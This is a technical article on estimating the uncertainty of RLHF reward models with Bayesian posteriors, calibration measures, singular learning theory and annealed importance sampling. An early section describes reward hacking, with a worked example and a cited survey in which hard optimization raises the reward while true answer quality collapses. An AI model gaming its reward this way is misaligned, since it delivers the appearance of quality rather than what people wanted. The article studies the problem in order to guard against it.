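# Annealed importance sampling and tempering for estimating the uncertainty of learned reward models

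## Reward models, their posterior and what calibrated uncertainty means

A reward model is a learned function that scores an AI system's outputs, most often a language model's answers to prompts, by how much people would like them. Developers fit it to human judgements and then train the language model to produce answers that score well. The usual reward model returns one number per answer, with no measure of how reliable that number is. The standard Bayesian remedy is to keep the whole range of parameter settings that fit the judgements, instead of a single best setting, and to weight each by its plausibility. This weighted range is called the posterior, and the spread of the scores its settings give to an answer measures the uncertainty in that answer's score.

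A neural network's posterior can't be written down in usable form, so the practical problem is how to sample from it. Annealed importance sampling (AIS), which Neal introduced in *Annealed Importance Sampling* (1998), starts from a broad distribution that is easy to sample and moves through many intermediate distributions towards one that is hard to sample, which statisticians call tempering. It is an open question whether tempering could give reward models trustworthy error bars once many human judgements have narrowed the posterior.

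### From comparisons to a score

People find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, as Liu, Shi and Sun point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), so the training data are mostly comparisons. Their running example comes from PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback. Someone asked two language models who the South African president is. One answered "Jacob Zuma". The other said it was Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update and advised checking a recent source. The person preferred the second answer, which gave one data point consisting of a prompt x, a winning response y⁺ and a losing response y⁻.

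To turn such choices into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability of a preference depends only on the difference between two rewards:

P(y⁺ beats y⁻ | x) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal rewards give a probability of one half, a lead of 1.5 gives 0.82 and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. Training then looks for the parameters θ that make the n observed choices most probable, which is the same as minimizing the loss

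L(θ) = −(1/n) Σᵢ log σ(r(xᵢ, yᵢ⁺; θ) − r(xᵢ, yᵢ⁻; θ))

A model that scores the Ramaphosa answer 1.5 higher than the other incurs a loss of 0.20 on that pair, and one that scores it 1.5 lower incurs 1.70. The size of the loss's slope with respect to the reward difference equals the probability the model gave to the wrong outcome, so confident mistakes have the most effect on the parameters. Developers usually build r from a pretrained language model by replacing its output layer with a "head" that produces a single number. If they freeze everything below the head, the reward becomes a weighted sum of fixed features, and fitting it is ordinary logistic regression on feature differences. Even then there are many weights. Liu and colleagues list 4,096 features for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model.

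The second stage of this pipeline, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains the language model to raise the score while staying close to its original behaviour. In the idealized version, the trained model gives an answer y a probability proportional to π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/λ), where π₀ is the original model and λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from it, so a small λ means hard optimization of the score.

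*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) contains a small example of what can go wrong. A language model has three possible answers, which it gives with probabilities 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. Their true acceptabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward is a mixture, 0.6 times the acceptability plus 0.4 times some irrelevant feature. Suppose the irrelevant feature is 1 for the rare third answer and 0 for the others. The three rewards are then 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64, and the arithmetic goes like this:

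| Optimization | Probability of the third answer | Average reward | Average true acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| Moderate (λ = 0.1) | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| Hard (λ = 0.02) | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

The reward keeps rising down the table, while what it stands for improves and then collapses. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes the same pattern in real systems across alignment methods and model sizes. Not every reward error causes this pattern. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward that is wrong by the same constant everywhere still ranks all answers correctly, so using it to choose the best of many answers does no harm. The damaging errors differ between competing answers and are large and positive for a few of them, which optimization then selects.

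This is the main reason to want uncertainty estimates. If the third answer's score came with one, training could discount the score accordingly. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive such a discount. When beliefs about a reward are Gaussian with mean μ and variance s², and the same λ sets the degree of caution, the reward is replaced by μ − s²/(2λ). In the example, with λ = 0.02, a standard deviation of 0.08 on the third answer (and none on the first) lowers its score from 0.64 to 0.48, below the first answer's 0.54. If the method reports half the proper standard deviation, the discount shrinks to a quarter, and the third answer drops only to 0.60 and still wins. More generally, Hahami and colleagues point out that the variance term is useful only if it tracks the true epistemic uncertainty, the part that comes from not having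 seen enough data.

### The posterior over rewards

The Bayesian account begins with a prior p(θ), a distribution over the parameters before any comparisons come in. For neural networks this is commonly a Gaussian centred on zero, and people choose it largely for convenience. The likelihood p(D | θ) is the probability of the observed choices D under the parameters θ. Under the Bradley-Terry model it is the product of n sigmoid terms, or exp(−n·L(θ)), so it contains the same information as the training loss. Bayes' rule combines the two:

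p(θ | D) = p(θ) · p(D | θ) / p(D)

The denominator p(D) is the marginal likelihood, the probability of the data averaged over the prior. Ordinary training with a penalty on large weights finds at best the highest point of this posterior and discards the rest.

To predict a new comparison, a Bayesian averages over everything that remains plausible. The result is the posterior predictive probability:

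P(y beats y′ | x, D) = ∫ σ(r(x, y; θ) − r(x, y′; θ)) · p(θ | D) dθ

Averaging the probabilities over the posterior can give a different result from applying the sigmoid to the average lead. Suppose half the posterior puts y ahead by 6 and the other half puts the two responses level. The average lead is 3, and the sigmoid of 3 is 0.95, but the average of the two probabilities is only 0.75. Averaging over the posterior is difficult because the integral runs over thousands of dimensions for a small head and billions for a whole network. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026), which applies the same average to models that score steps of reasoning, calls it generally intractable and substitutes a weighted sum over a few trained models.

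A predictive probability of one half can mean two quite different things. Take a prompt with a terse answer and a thorough one. In one situation, thousands of labels on similar pairs have split evenly, and every plausible θ gives the thorough answer a probability of 0.5. In another, nobody has labelled anything similar; half the posterior gives the thorough answer 0.9 and the other half gives it 0.1. The prediction is 0.5 both times. Write p for the probability under a particular θ and Y for the label (1 if the thorough answer wins). The variance of the label then splits into two parts:

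Var(Y) = Var[p] + E[p(1 − p)]

The first part is epistemic uncertainty, and the second is aleatoric uncertainty, the noise that no amount of data would remove. The sum is 0 + 0.25 for the evenly split labels and 0.16 + 0.09 for the unfamiliar pair. The totals are equal, but one more label in favour of the thorough answer leaves the prediction at 0.5 for the evenly split labels and moves it to 0.82 for the unfamiliar pair.

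*RewardUQ* (2026), an ETH Zurich comparison of uncertainty methods, explains that under the plain Bradley-Terry model, all the noise is in the act of choosing. The reward function is fixed but unknown, so any uncertainty about a reward is epistemic. Some developers train reward models that output a variance alongside each score. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) classifies this variance as aleatoric, a measure of ambiguity in human taste, and reserves the epistemic label for posteriors over the model's weights. Only such a posterior would flag the rare third answer as unfamiliar.

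### What it means to be calibrated

A model is calibrated when its stated uncertainty matches how often its predictions are right. Calibration has at least three versions, which differ in what they can detect.

The most common version concerns predicted preference probabilities. Among all pairs to which the model gives probability q, the first response should win a fraction q of the time, for every q. The expected calibration error (ECE) measures the average departure from this. Evaluators sort the n test pairs into bins by predicted probability and compute

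ECE ≈ Σₘ (nₘ/n) · |fₘ − qₘ|

where bin m holds nₘ pairs, the first response won a fraction fₘ of them, and the average prediction was qₘ. A bin with a tenth of the pairs, an average prediction of 0.8 and a win rate of 0.7 adds 0.01. There is one technicality. Preference datasets store the winner first, so the raw labels would all be 1, and *RewardUQ* therefore enters every test pair in both orders.

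A model may also report bounds on the preference for y over y′, computed from an interval for each reward. The lower bound is the sigmoid of the bottom of y's interval minus the top of y′'s, and the upper bound is the sigmoid of the top of y's interval minus the bottom of y′'s. *RewardUQ* counts the bounds as calibrated if the first response wins at least a fraction a of the pairs with lower bound a, and at most a fraction b of the pairs with upper bound b. The calibration error does not penalize bounds for being too loose.

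A predictor can therefore be perfectly calibrated and still useless. One that answers 0.5 for every pair has an ECE of zero, because each pair appears in both orders and the first response wins exactly half the time. If its bounds are 0 and 1, its bound error is also zero. Tighter bounds can get the same score and still be wrong. Suppose nine in ten people prefer the same response in every pair, and a model reports the interval from 0.4 to 0.6 for all of them. Half the entries in the doubled test set have a true probability of 0.9 and half have 0.1, so the overall win rate is 0.5. This falls inside the interval, so the bound error is zero even though the true probability is outside the bounds for every entry. To catch this, an evaluator also has to measure how often the model makes confident predictions. *RewardUQ* calls a prediction confident when the two reward intervals do not overlap,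 and it counts right and wrong confident predictions separately; both counts are zero for the predictor that always answers 0.5.

ECE has two further limitations as a guard against over-optimization. It depends only on the predicted probability, so it can't distinguish the evenly split pair from the unfamiliar pair. It also averages over the test distribution, so errors on rare answers have little effect on it. In the three-answer example, a pair of answers drawn from the original model includes the rare third one about 4 percent of the time. If the predictions for all of those pairs were off by 0.3, the ECE would rise by at most 0.012, and *RewardUQ* accepted configurations with an ECE of up to 0.05 when it tuned its models. A reward model can therefore have a low ECE and still be badly wrong about the answer that hard optimization will select.

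The third version of calibration comes from Bayesian inference. A credible set at level 1 − α is a region C(D) that contains a share 1 − α of the posterior probability. It can be a region of parameters or, more usefully here, an interval for a quantity computed from them, such as the difference between two rewards. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) stresses that, unlike with a classical confidence interval, the data and the interval are fixed and the probability statement is about the parameter. Coverage, by contrast, is how often the set contains the true value over many repetitions.

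### Calibrated on average, and only on average

The two are connected. *Coverage is not enough* (2026) defines the coverage of a credible region as the fraction of repetitions in which it contains the true parameter, where each repetition draws a truth from the prior and then data from the model given that truth. Harris and Breheny (2025), in *A New Perspective on High Dimensional Confidence Intervals*, give a short proof that this fraction equals the stated level. Let Cover(θ) be the probability that C(D) contains θ when θ is the truth. Then

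∫ Cover(θ) p(θ) dθ = ∫∫ 1[θ ∈ C(D)] · p(D | θ) · p(θ) dD dθ

= ∫ ( ∫ 1[θ ∈ C(D)] · p(θ | D) dθ ) · p(D) dD

= ∫ (1 − α) · p(D) dD = 1 − α

The middle step uses Bayes' rule to replace p(D | θ)p(θ) with p(θ | D)p(D). The inner integral is then 1 − α by the definition of a credible set. The result requires the prior and likelihood to be the ones that generated the true θ and the data, but it doesn't require a large sample or a bell-shaped posterior.

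It also gives no guarantee for any single true value. Harris and Breheny illustrate this with an 80 percent credible interval for a parameter θ that has a standard normal prior and is observed once with standard normal noise. The interval extends 0.91 on either side of half the observed value, so its coverage at a given θ is Φ(θ + 1.81) − Φ(θ − 1.81), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Coverage is 93 percent when θ is 0, 79 percent when it is 1, 43 percent when it is 2, and 12 percent when it is 3. The interval is pulled towards the prior mean of 0, which raises coverage for values of θ near 0 and lowers it for values far away. Averaged over the prior, coverage is exactly 80 percent.

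More data weaken the pull. With a hundred observations instead of one, coverage at θ = 3 recovers to 78 percent, which fits the remark in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* that credible intervals typically have classical coverage only asymptotically. But this example has a hundred observations of a single parameter. A reward network has far more parameters, and the comparisons barely constrain some directions in parameter space.

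This matters for reward models because the annotators have one fixed set of preferences, which was not drawn by sampling network weights from a Gaussian. Drawing simulated truths from the posterior would focus the calibration check on reward functions near those that fit the data, but even exact inference can fail such a check. Cai, Greengard and colleagues (2026) found this with the same normal model in *Approximate posterior recalibration*. Adjusting the exact posterior to pass the check would shrink its standard deviation from 0.71 to 0.61 and make it overconfident. They remain open to the idea for hierarchical models, in which many similar groups stand in for repeated draws from the prior.

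The average-case result is useful for testing software. In simulation-based calibration, the analyst draws parameters from the prior, simulates data from them, runs the sampling algorithm, and finds where each true value ranks among the samples. If the algorithm works, the ranks are uniformly distributed. Cai and colleagues deliberately made a posterior three times too narrow, so that a nominal 95 percent interval contained the truth only about 49 percent of the time. The simulations revealed the error and gave a correction factor of 3.08, and widening the posterior by that factor brought coverage back to 95.1 percent. The test cannot show whether the model itself is right, and *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (2018) explicitly limits its scope to the computational side of an analysis.

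### Uncertainty belongs to differences

Another trap is specific to preference data. Adding any amount c(x) to the rewards of all responses to a prompt x leaves the differences between those rewards unchanged, so the likelihood does not change either. The data never narrow down c(x), however many comparisons there are, so any posterior spread in that direction comes from the prior.

Suppose the posterior consists of two equally plausible parameter settings. The first scores two answers 2 and 1; the second scores them 7 and 6. Both give the first answer a 73 percent chance of winning, so there is no disagreement about the preference at all. Yet each reward on its own has a standard deviation of 2.5. Intervals one standard deviation wide on each side are 2 to 7 and 1 to 6, and combining their ends as described above gives bounds on the preference of 0.02 and 0.998. The uncertainty is an artefact.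 *RewardUQ* reports that practitioners often overlook this, and its ensembles include a penalty that keeps each pair's rewards centred on zero. The cleaner solution is to compute the quantity that the data bear on:

Var[r(x, y) − r(x, y′)] = Var[r(x, y)] + Var[r(x, y′)] − 2·Cov[r(x, y), r(x, y′)]

In the example this is 6.25 + 6.25 − 12.5 = 0. An error bar on a reward therefore means little unless we state which response the reward is measured against.

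The constant is harmless in RLHF because the factor exp(c(x)/λ) cancels when the probabilities for each prompt are normalized. It matters when people compare scores across prompts, for instance to pick the best 30 percent of a training set. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) took six open reward models and subtracted from each score the average score of reference answers to the same prompt. This left the ranking of answers within each prompt unchanged, but the helpfulness of the selected answers fell for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Trained reward models therefore contain some useful information about the constant, presumably from what the network generalizes across prompts or from ratings in the training data. A posterior built on the Bradley-Terry likelihood gives no data-based estimate of how reliable that information is.

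### The argument for tempering

The case for AIS is that exact Bayesian inference has the right coverage on average over the prior, at any sample size. A good enough sampler would bring reward models close to exact inference, and the spread of the sampled reward differences would then be their calibrated uncertainty, even after the data have narrowed the posterior. That conclusion follows if five premises hold.

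1. **The tempered path is affordable.** AIS moves through distributions proportional to the prior times the likelihood raised to a power β, which climbs from 0 (the prior) to 1 (the posterior). Every step costs computation, and the total has to stay within reach for a reward model of useful size and a preference dataset of useful length.

2. **The samples equilibrate, or the weights repair it.** At each β the samples should settle into the distribution for that β. When they lag behind, AIS corrects for it by weighting them. Neal shows that the weighted estimates converge to the correct values as the number of runs grows, so the premise is really that an affordable number of runs is enough.

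3. **The likelihoods are exact.** Both the moves and the weights use p(D | θ), a product over every comparison in the dataset. Neural network training normally works from small random batches, which give only a noisy estimate of the log-likelihood, and even an unbiased estimate of a logarithm becomes biased after exponentiation.

4. **Failure is visible.** If the samples miss part of the posterior, or a few of them hold nearly all the weight, some quantity that the user can compute has to reveal it. Otherwise an interval that is narrow because the sampler got stuck looks the same as one that is narrow because the data are informative.

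5. **The preference model is right enough to trust its posterior.** The coverage result assumes that the prior generated the truth and that the Bradley-Terry model generated the choices. Real annotators depart from this to some degree, and no amount of sampling corrects for it.

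## How a posterior concentrates as preference data accumulate

The argument for AIS has to hold for large datasets, which narrow the posterior unevenly. The same comparisons can remove almost all the uncertainty about some reward differences and leave the uncertainty about others exactly as it was under the prior.

Castillo (2024), in *Bayesian nonparametric statistics*, gives the usual definition of concentration. Suppose a true parameter θ₀ generated the data, and choose some distance d between parameters. The posterior contracts at rate εₙ if the posterior probability of being farther than εₙ from θ₀ vanishes on average over datasets:

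E[ P(d(θ, θ₀) > εₙ | D) ] → 0 as n → ∞

In Harris and Breheny's example of a normal mean, the posterior standard deviation after n observations is 1/√(n + 1), so it falls from 0.71 after one observation to 0.10 after a hundred. The distance d can be measured between parameters or between the functions they produce, and for neural networks the two choices give very different results.

### When the limit is Gaussian

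Under the conditions of the Bernstein-von Mises theorem, the posterior after n observations approaches a Gaussian centred on the maximum-likelihood estimate (the parameters that make the data most probable), with covariance I(θ₀)⁻¹/n. The total variation distance between the two distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same region, tends to zero as n grows. The Fisher information I(θ₀) is the average curvature of the loss at the true parameters θ₀, and it measures how much information one observation provides about each direction in parameter space.

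The practical benefit, as *Semiparametric posterior limits* (2013) explains, is that credible sets become confidence sets, so a 95 percent credible set contains θ₀ in about 95 percent of datasets, whatever the value of θ₀. Exact Bayesian inference alone guarantees this coverage only on average over the prior. In the paper's simulations, the Gaussian limit becomes a good approximation to the posterior at several hundred to several thousand observations.

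*A Bernstein-von Mises Theorem for Generalized Fiducial Distributions* (2024) gives the classical conditions: independent observations from a correctly specified, regular model with a fixed, finite number of parameters. Regularity requires, among other things, that the parameters be identifiable, so that different values give different distributions of data, and that the Fisher information be non-singular, so that the loss curves upwards in every direction. The prior must also have positive density near θ₀. *A deterministic and computable Bernstein-von Mises theorem* (2019) points out that the Gaussian shape doesn't require correct specification, although a wrong model's posterior may concentrate on a wrong answer.

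In practice, assuming a fixed number of parameters means assuming that the number is small compared with the amount of data. Spokoiny (2013), in *Bernstein – von Mises Theorem for growing parameter dimension*, proves a version of the theorem for p parameters and n observations that requires p³/n to be small. For a reward head on LLaMA's 4,096 features, p³ is about 69 billion, so n would have to be far larger than that. Spokoiny's condition covers every smooth family of models, and logistic regression with a sensible prior may need much less data. Even so, the Gaussian limit is not a safe assumption for a head of that size, let alone for a whole network.

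### Ten thousand comparisons on one feature

For example, a linear reward might be w₁ times an answer's thoroughness plus w₂ times its length, where both weights have independent normal priors with mean 0 and variance 1. Annotators compare 10,000 pairs of answers. The two answers in each pair are equally long and differ by one unit of thoroughness, and annotators choose the more thorough one about half the time.

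If z is the vector of feature differences in a comparison and p is the predicted probability of the choice, the curvature of the loss for that comparison is p(1 − p)·zzᵀ. Here p is close to 0.5 and z is (1, 0), so each comparison contributes 0.25 to what the data reveal about w₁ and nothing to what they reveal about w₂. Adding the contributions to the prior's precision (the inverse of its variance) gives

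precision of w₁ = 1 + 10,000 × 0.25 = 2,501, so its standard deviation is 1/√2,501 ≈ 0.02

precision of w₂ = 1 + 10,000 × 0 = 1, so its standard deviation is still 1

For new pairs of answers, this means:

| The pair differs by one unit in | Standard deviation of the reward difference | 95% interval for the preference probability |
|---|---|---|
| Thoroughness | 0.02 | 0.49 to 0.51 |
| Length | 1.00 | 0.12 to 0.88 |
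| Both | 1.00 | 0.12 to 0.88 |

Another million comparisons of the same kind would improve only the first row. Ten comparisons between answers of different lengths would improve the other two rows more, raising the precision of w₂ to 3.5 and cutting its standard deviation to 0.53. A comparison also adds less precision when its outcome is predictable. If one answer's reward is 3 higher than the other's, the comparison adds about 0.045 instead of 0.25.

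The variance for the unfamiliar pair is about 2,500 times that for the familiar one, and a caution discount proportional to the variance, like the one Hahami and colleagues derive, would be larger by the same factor. A developer would want this, but the standard deviation of 1 comes entirely from the prior. It would have been 2 with a prior variance of 4, and 0.1 with a prior variance of 0.01. If the annotators' true weight on length is 3, the 95 percent interval excludes it, no matter how many equally long pairs they compare. The Fisher information is singular, so the Bernstein-von Mises theorem gives no guarantee about length. An error bar for unfamiliar answers is therefore only as good as the prior, even if it comes from the exact posterior. Castillo warns that in high-dimensional models the prior's influence typically doesn't fade without special care.

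Real data seldom separate features so neatly. Suppose the more thorough answer was always one unit longer too. Then z is always (1, 1), and the data determine only the sum w₁ + w₂, whose standard deviation falls to 0.02. Each weight keeps a standard deviation of 0.71. The posterior over the reward difference between two answers is very narrow when length and thoroughness rise together, but wide when one answer is longer without being more thorough, and optimization against the reward can easily produce such answers.

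### Weights that never settle

In that last case the weights remain uncertain while the predictions for familiar pairs do not. Neural networks behave like this on a much larger scale. The smallest example is a "network" with one weight in each of two layers, so that the reward is a·b times a single feature. Let the prior spread a and b uniformly between −1 and 1, and let annotators again split evenly on pairs that differ by one unit. The likelihood depends only on the product, and for small products it is proportional to exp(−n(ab)²/8). Integrating over the square gives these standard deviations:

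| Comparisons | Either weight, a or b | The product ab |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.58 | 0.33 |
| 10,000 | 0.33 | 0.018 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.27 | 0.0018 |

With a hundred times more data, the posterior on the product ab becomes about ten times narrower, as in ordinary statistics, but the posteriors on the individual weights a and b barely change. The plausible settings form a cross, with one weight near zero and the other almost any value, and no Gaussian has this shape. At the centre of the cross, where both weights are zero, the loss has no curvature in any direction.

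*Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics* (Watanabe, 2022) shows that the pattern is general. It compares the probability that the best parameters give to an observation with the probability that θ gives to it. Under the posterior, the log of the ratio between them shrinks like 1/√n, even when whole surfaces of parameters fit equally well. The result covers observations from the same source as the training data, but those equally good parameters can still disagree on unfamiliar prompts.

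Larger networks have many more such redundancies. Exchanging two hidden units along with their connections leaves the function unchanged, as does flipping the sign of all the weights into and out of a tanh unit. A layer of ten tanh units therefore has about 3.7 billion equivalent settings. A sampler needs to find only one of them, because they all give the same rewards. With ReLU units, multiplying the weights into a unit by any positive number and dividing the weights out of it by the same number also leaves the function unchanged, so each setting lies on a continuous curve of equivalent settings with the same loss.

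Each preference comparison adds curvature along a single direction in weight space, so 1,000 comparisons provide no information about at least 3,096 of the 4,096 directions in a LLaMA-sized head. In a network with 7 billion trainable weights, 100,000 comparisons add no curvature in more than 99.99 percent of the directions.

### Replacing the parameter count

Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, calls a model regular if it is identifiable and its Fisher information is positive definite everywhere, and singular otherwise. Neural networks are singular, so Watanabe's singular learning theory describes their posteriors by volume instead of curvature.

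Let K(θ) be the expected loss at θ minus the lowest achievable loss. With n comparisons, the likelihood at θ is lower than at the optimum by a factor of roughly exp(−nK(θ)), so a setting stays plausible as long as K(θ) is below about 1/n. The question is then how much of the parameter space satisfies K(θ) < ε for a small ε. Near an optimum, this volume follows the law

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

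The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, unrelated to the RLHF penalty also written as λ. The multiplicity m is a whole number with a much weaker effect. In a regular model with d parameters, K is quadratic, so the plausible range has a width of about √ε in each direction and λ is d/2. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, give two examples with two parameters: K = w₁² + w₂² has λ = 1, and the flatter K = w₁²w₂⁴ has λ = 1/4. λ is 1/2 both in the example with thoroughness and length, where w₂ has no effect on the loss, and for the product ab, where m = 2.

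Putting ε = 1/n gives the theory's central approximation. Up to smaller terms and a normalizing constant that all regions share, the posterior mass of a region around its best parameter θ* is

log mass ≈ −n · L(θ*) − λ · log n

In a regular model the second term would be (d/2) · log n. We can check the approximation on the linear example, where λ · log n is 4.6. Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*, define the Occam factor as the width of the posterior divided by the width of the prior. In the linear example this factor is about 1/50, and its logarithm is −3.9. The magnitudes differ by 0.7, and this difference stays constant as n grows.

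The Occam factor also shows how far a tempered path has to go. If each of 4,096 weights narrowed by a factor of 50, the posterior would occupy about one part in 10^6959 of the prior's volume. No practical number of draws from the prior would land there, so AIS needs intermediate temperatures, and more of them as the posterior narrows. Strong contraction does not imply a bad model, however. Lotfi and colleagues note that a model with a diffuse prior can contract quickly around solutions that the data easily identify, and predict well afterwards.

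The two terms in the formula can favor different regions. Suppose region A has λ = 50 and region B has λ = 100, but B's loss is lower by 0.01 per comparison. Ignoring the smaller terms, A's log mass minus B's is 50 · log n − 0.01n. A holds about 126 times as much mass as B at 54,000 comparisons, but by 55,000 B holds about 70 times as much as A. Watanabe's review mentions phase transitions of this kind as the sample grows. They matter for tempering because raising the likelihood to the power β acts much like having βn comparisons, so an annealing run on a larger dataset can go through the same switch partway along its path.

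The theory predicts that the posterior predictive distribution's expected loss exceeds the lowest achievable loss by about λ/n. With λ = 50 and 10,000 comparisons, the excess is 0.005, compared with a loss of 0.69 for guessing at random. This explains how a network with far more parameters than data can still predict familiar preferences well. But the expected loss is an average over comparisons like those in the training set. In the linear example, λ/n is only 0.00005 even though the data contain no information about length, and λ is low precisely because w₂ never affects the training loss. A low λ is therefore not evidence that a reward model can be trusted on answers that differ in new ways.

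The theory also requires the log-likelihood to be analytic in the parameters and its variance to satisfy a condition. That condition holds automatically if some setting of the network's parameters reproduces the true distribution exactly. Lau and colleagues say it is unclear how reasonable the variance condition is for real data.

### Estimating λ

Exact values of λ are hard to get. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) presents an algorithm that always finishes, but for functions of two parameters. For anything like a neural network, researchers have to estimate λ by sampling, and the method they use is itself a form of tempering. Watanabe proves that the average of nLₙ, where Lₙ is the training loss, over the tempered posterior at β = 1/log n is approximately nLₙ(θ*) + λ · log n. Rearranging gives the estimator

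λ̂ = nβ · ( E_β[Lₙ(θ)] − Lₙ(θ*) )

For a million comparisons, β is about 0.07. The estimator measures how much the loss rises when the parameters are sampled at that β. If the rise is small, the region of low loss is large and λ is small.

Lau and colleagues make this practical for large networks by measuring λ around one trained solution, θ*, which gives the local learning coefficient. They draw samples with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which follows the gradient from a small random batch of data and adds Gaussian noise at every step. A Gaussian term pulls the samples back towards θ*. They tested the estimates on deep linear networks, for which λ is known from theory. These networks are larger versions of the ab example, with stacks of weight matrices and no nonlinearity between them. The estimates followed the theoretical values closely in networks of up to 100 million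 parameters, even when θ* came from ordinary training instead of being a known optimum.

The estimate λ̂ is sensitive to the sampler's step size. Too small a step leaves the sampler short of equilibrium and makes λ̂ too low, while too large a step makes it too high or makes the run diverge. If the samples drift to a region with lower loss than θ*, λ̂ can be negative. Lau and colleagues removed the negative and divergent runs by hand from their experiments on ResNet18, an image classifier. Nobody knows the true λ for that network, so they relied on comparisons between training runs rather than on the values themselves. They also conjecture, without proof, that the Gaussian pull preserves the right coefficient.

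Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, ran a stricter test of five samplers, using constructed parameter settings whose own λ is known exactly. The earlier comparison used the smallest λ among all optimal parameter settings of a linear network, which is only a lower bound for a randomly chosen one. Every sampler was right on average at some step size, but a significant fraction of plain SGLD runs diverged at those step sizes. SGLD's estimates were accurate at typical optima and consistently too low at the most degenerate ones. Two variants that adapt the step size to each parameter gave less scattered estimates and worked over a wider range of sampler settings, but they overestimated λ at typical optima.

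Existing guarantees for SGLD do not apply to linear networks with two or more layers, because the gradient grows faster than they allow. Hitchcock and Hoogland consider SGLD's success in practice an open theoretical problem. They also estimated λ for attention heads in a small language model, where the true value is not available. With too large a step, the variant based on the RMSProp optimizer returned no number. Plain SGLD could return a plausible but wrong estimate with no obvious warning, even though it only had to explore the area around a single solution.

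## How annealed importance sampling works

The simplest way to sample from a posterior is importance sampling, which uses no tempering. It draws parameter settings from the prior and weights each one by how well it fits the comparisons. Its estimates converge to the right values as the number of draws grows, but a narrow posterior requires impractically many draws.

### Why draws from the prior run out

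Suppose the settings θ₁ to θ_N come from the prior, and each gets the weight ωᵢ = p(D | θᵢ). The posterior average of any quantity a(θ) is then approximately

Σᵢ ωᵢ a(θᵢ) / Σᵢ ωᵢ

There is no need to know p(D), because it would divide the top and the bottom alike.

In the earlier example with 10,000 evenly split comparisons on thoroughness, the standard deviation of w₁ is 1 under the prior and 0.02 under the posterior. About 3 percent of prior draws land within two posterior standard deviations of the posterior's centre, which is wasteful but workable. If the reward instead has ten features, each with its own 10,000 comparisons, only about one draw in 10¹⁵ lands that close on all ten. In a sample of a million, every draw fits badly, and because the likelihood falls off steeply, the least bad draw usually gets almost all the weight.

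Sanz-Alonso and Wang (2020), in *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling*, measure the waste by ρ, which is one plus the variance of the weights after scaling them to average 1. N draws from the prior are about as informative as N/ρ draws from the posterior. For a Gaussian prior and posterior, ρ has a closed formula, which gives 35 for one feature and 3 × 10¹⁵ for ten. With a hundred times as many comparisons, ρ grows by a factor of 10 for each feature, or 10¹⁰ for all ten. Sanz-Alonso and Wang also simulate a problem with five parameters and observation noise of size γ, where in theory ρ grows like γ⁻⁵ as the noise shrinks. A single weight came to dominate the rest when the number of draws grew only as γ⁻⁴, but this happened much less often when it grew as γ⁻⁶.

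The variance of the weights somewhat overstates the number of draws needed. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that under fairly general conditions the necessary number is roughly exp(KL), where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the posterior average of the log of the ratio of posterior to prior density. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) explains that the two criteria differ because rare, very large weights dominate a variance, while taking logarithms reduces their influence. In the ten-feature example exp(KL) is about 7 × 10¹⁴, so the method is impractical even by the more lenient criterion.

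### One run, step by step

AIS replaces the single jump from prior to posterior with many small ones. The user picks a schedule of inverse temperatures, 0 = β₀ < β₁ < … < β_T = 1, and with it a sequence of unnormalized densities along the geometric path:

f_t(θ) = p(θ) · p(D | θ)^β_t

In Neal's procedure, one run goes like this:

1. Draw θ₀ from the prior and set the weight ω to 1.
2. Raise the inverse temperature from β_(t−1) to β_t, and multiply ω by f_t(θ_(t−1)) / f_(t−1)(θ_(t−1)). The prior cancels in this ratio, which leaves p(D | θ_(t−1)) to the power β_t − β_(t−1).
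3. Move from θ_(t−1) to θ_t with a random transition M_t that leaves the distribution at β_t invariant.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until β reaches 1, then record θ_T and ω.

A transition leaves a distribution invariant if a sample from the distribution still follows it after the transition. The Metropolis update, the classic example, adds symmetric random noise to θ to propose θ′, accepts θ′ with probability min(1, f_t(θ′)/f_t(θ)), and otherwise keeps θ. One transition can consist of many such updates. The user repeats the whole run N times independently.

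In terms of the training loss L from the Bradley-Terry model, the log of the final weight is

log ω = −n · Σ_t (β_t − β_(t−1)) · L(θ_(t−1))

Neal suggests computing with log ω, which is practically necessary for preference data. The probability of 10,000 evenly split choices is at most 2^(−10,000), far too small for ordinary floating-point numbers to represent.

Take the one-feature example again, where the likelihood is close to 2^(−10,000) · exp(−1,250 w₁²). Leaving out the constant, a short run with β = 0, 0.01, 0.1 and 1 might look like this:

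| β rises to | Current value of w₁ | Factor for ω |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.50 (drawn from the prior) | 0.044 |
| 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.080 |
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.17 |

A last move at β = 1 might then take w₁ to −0.01. The run would return −0.01 with a weight of about 0.0006. Plain importance sampling would have kept the first value, 0.50, and given it a weight of about 10⁻¹³⁶.

### Why the weights are correct

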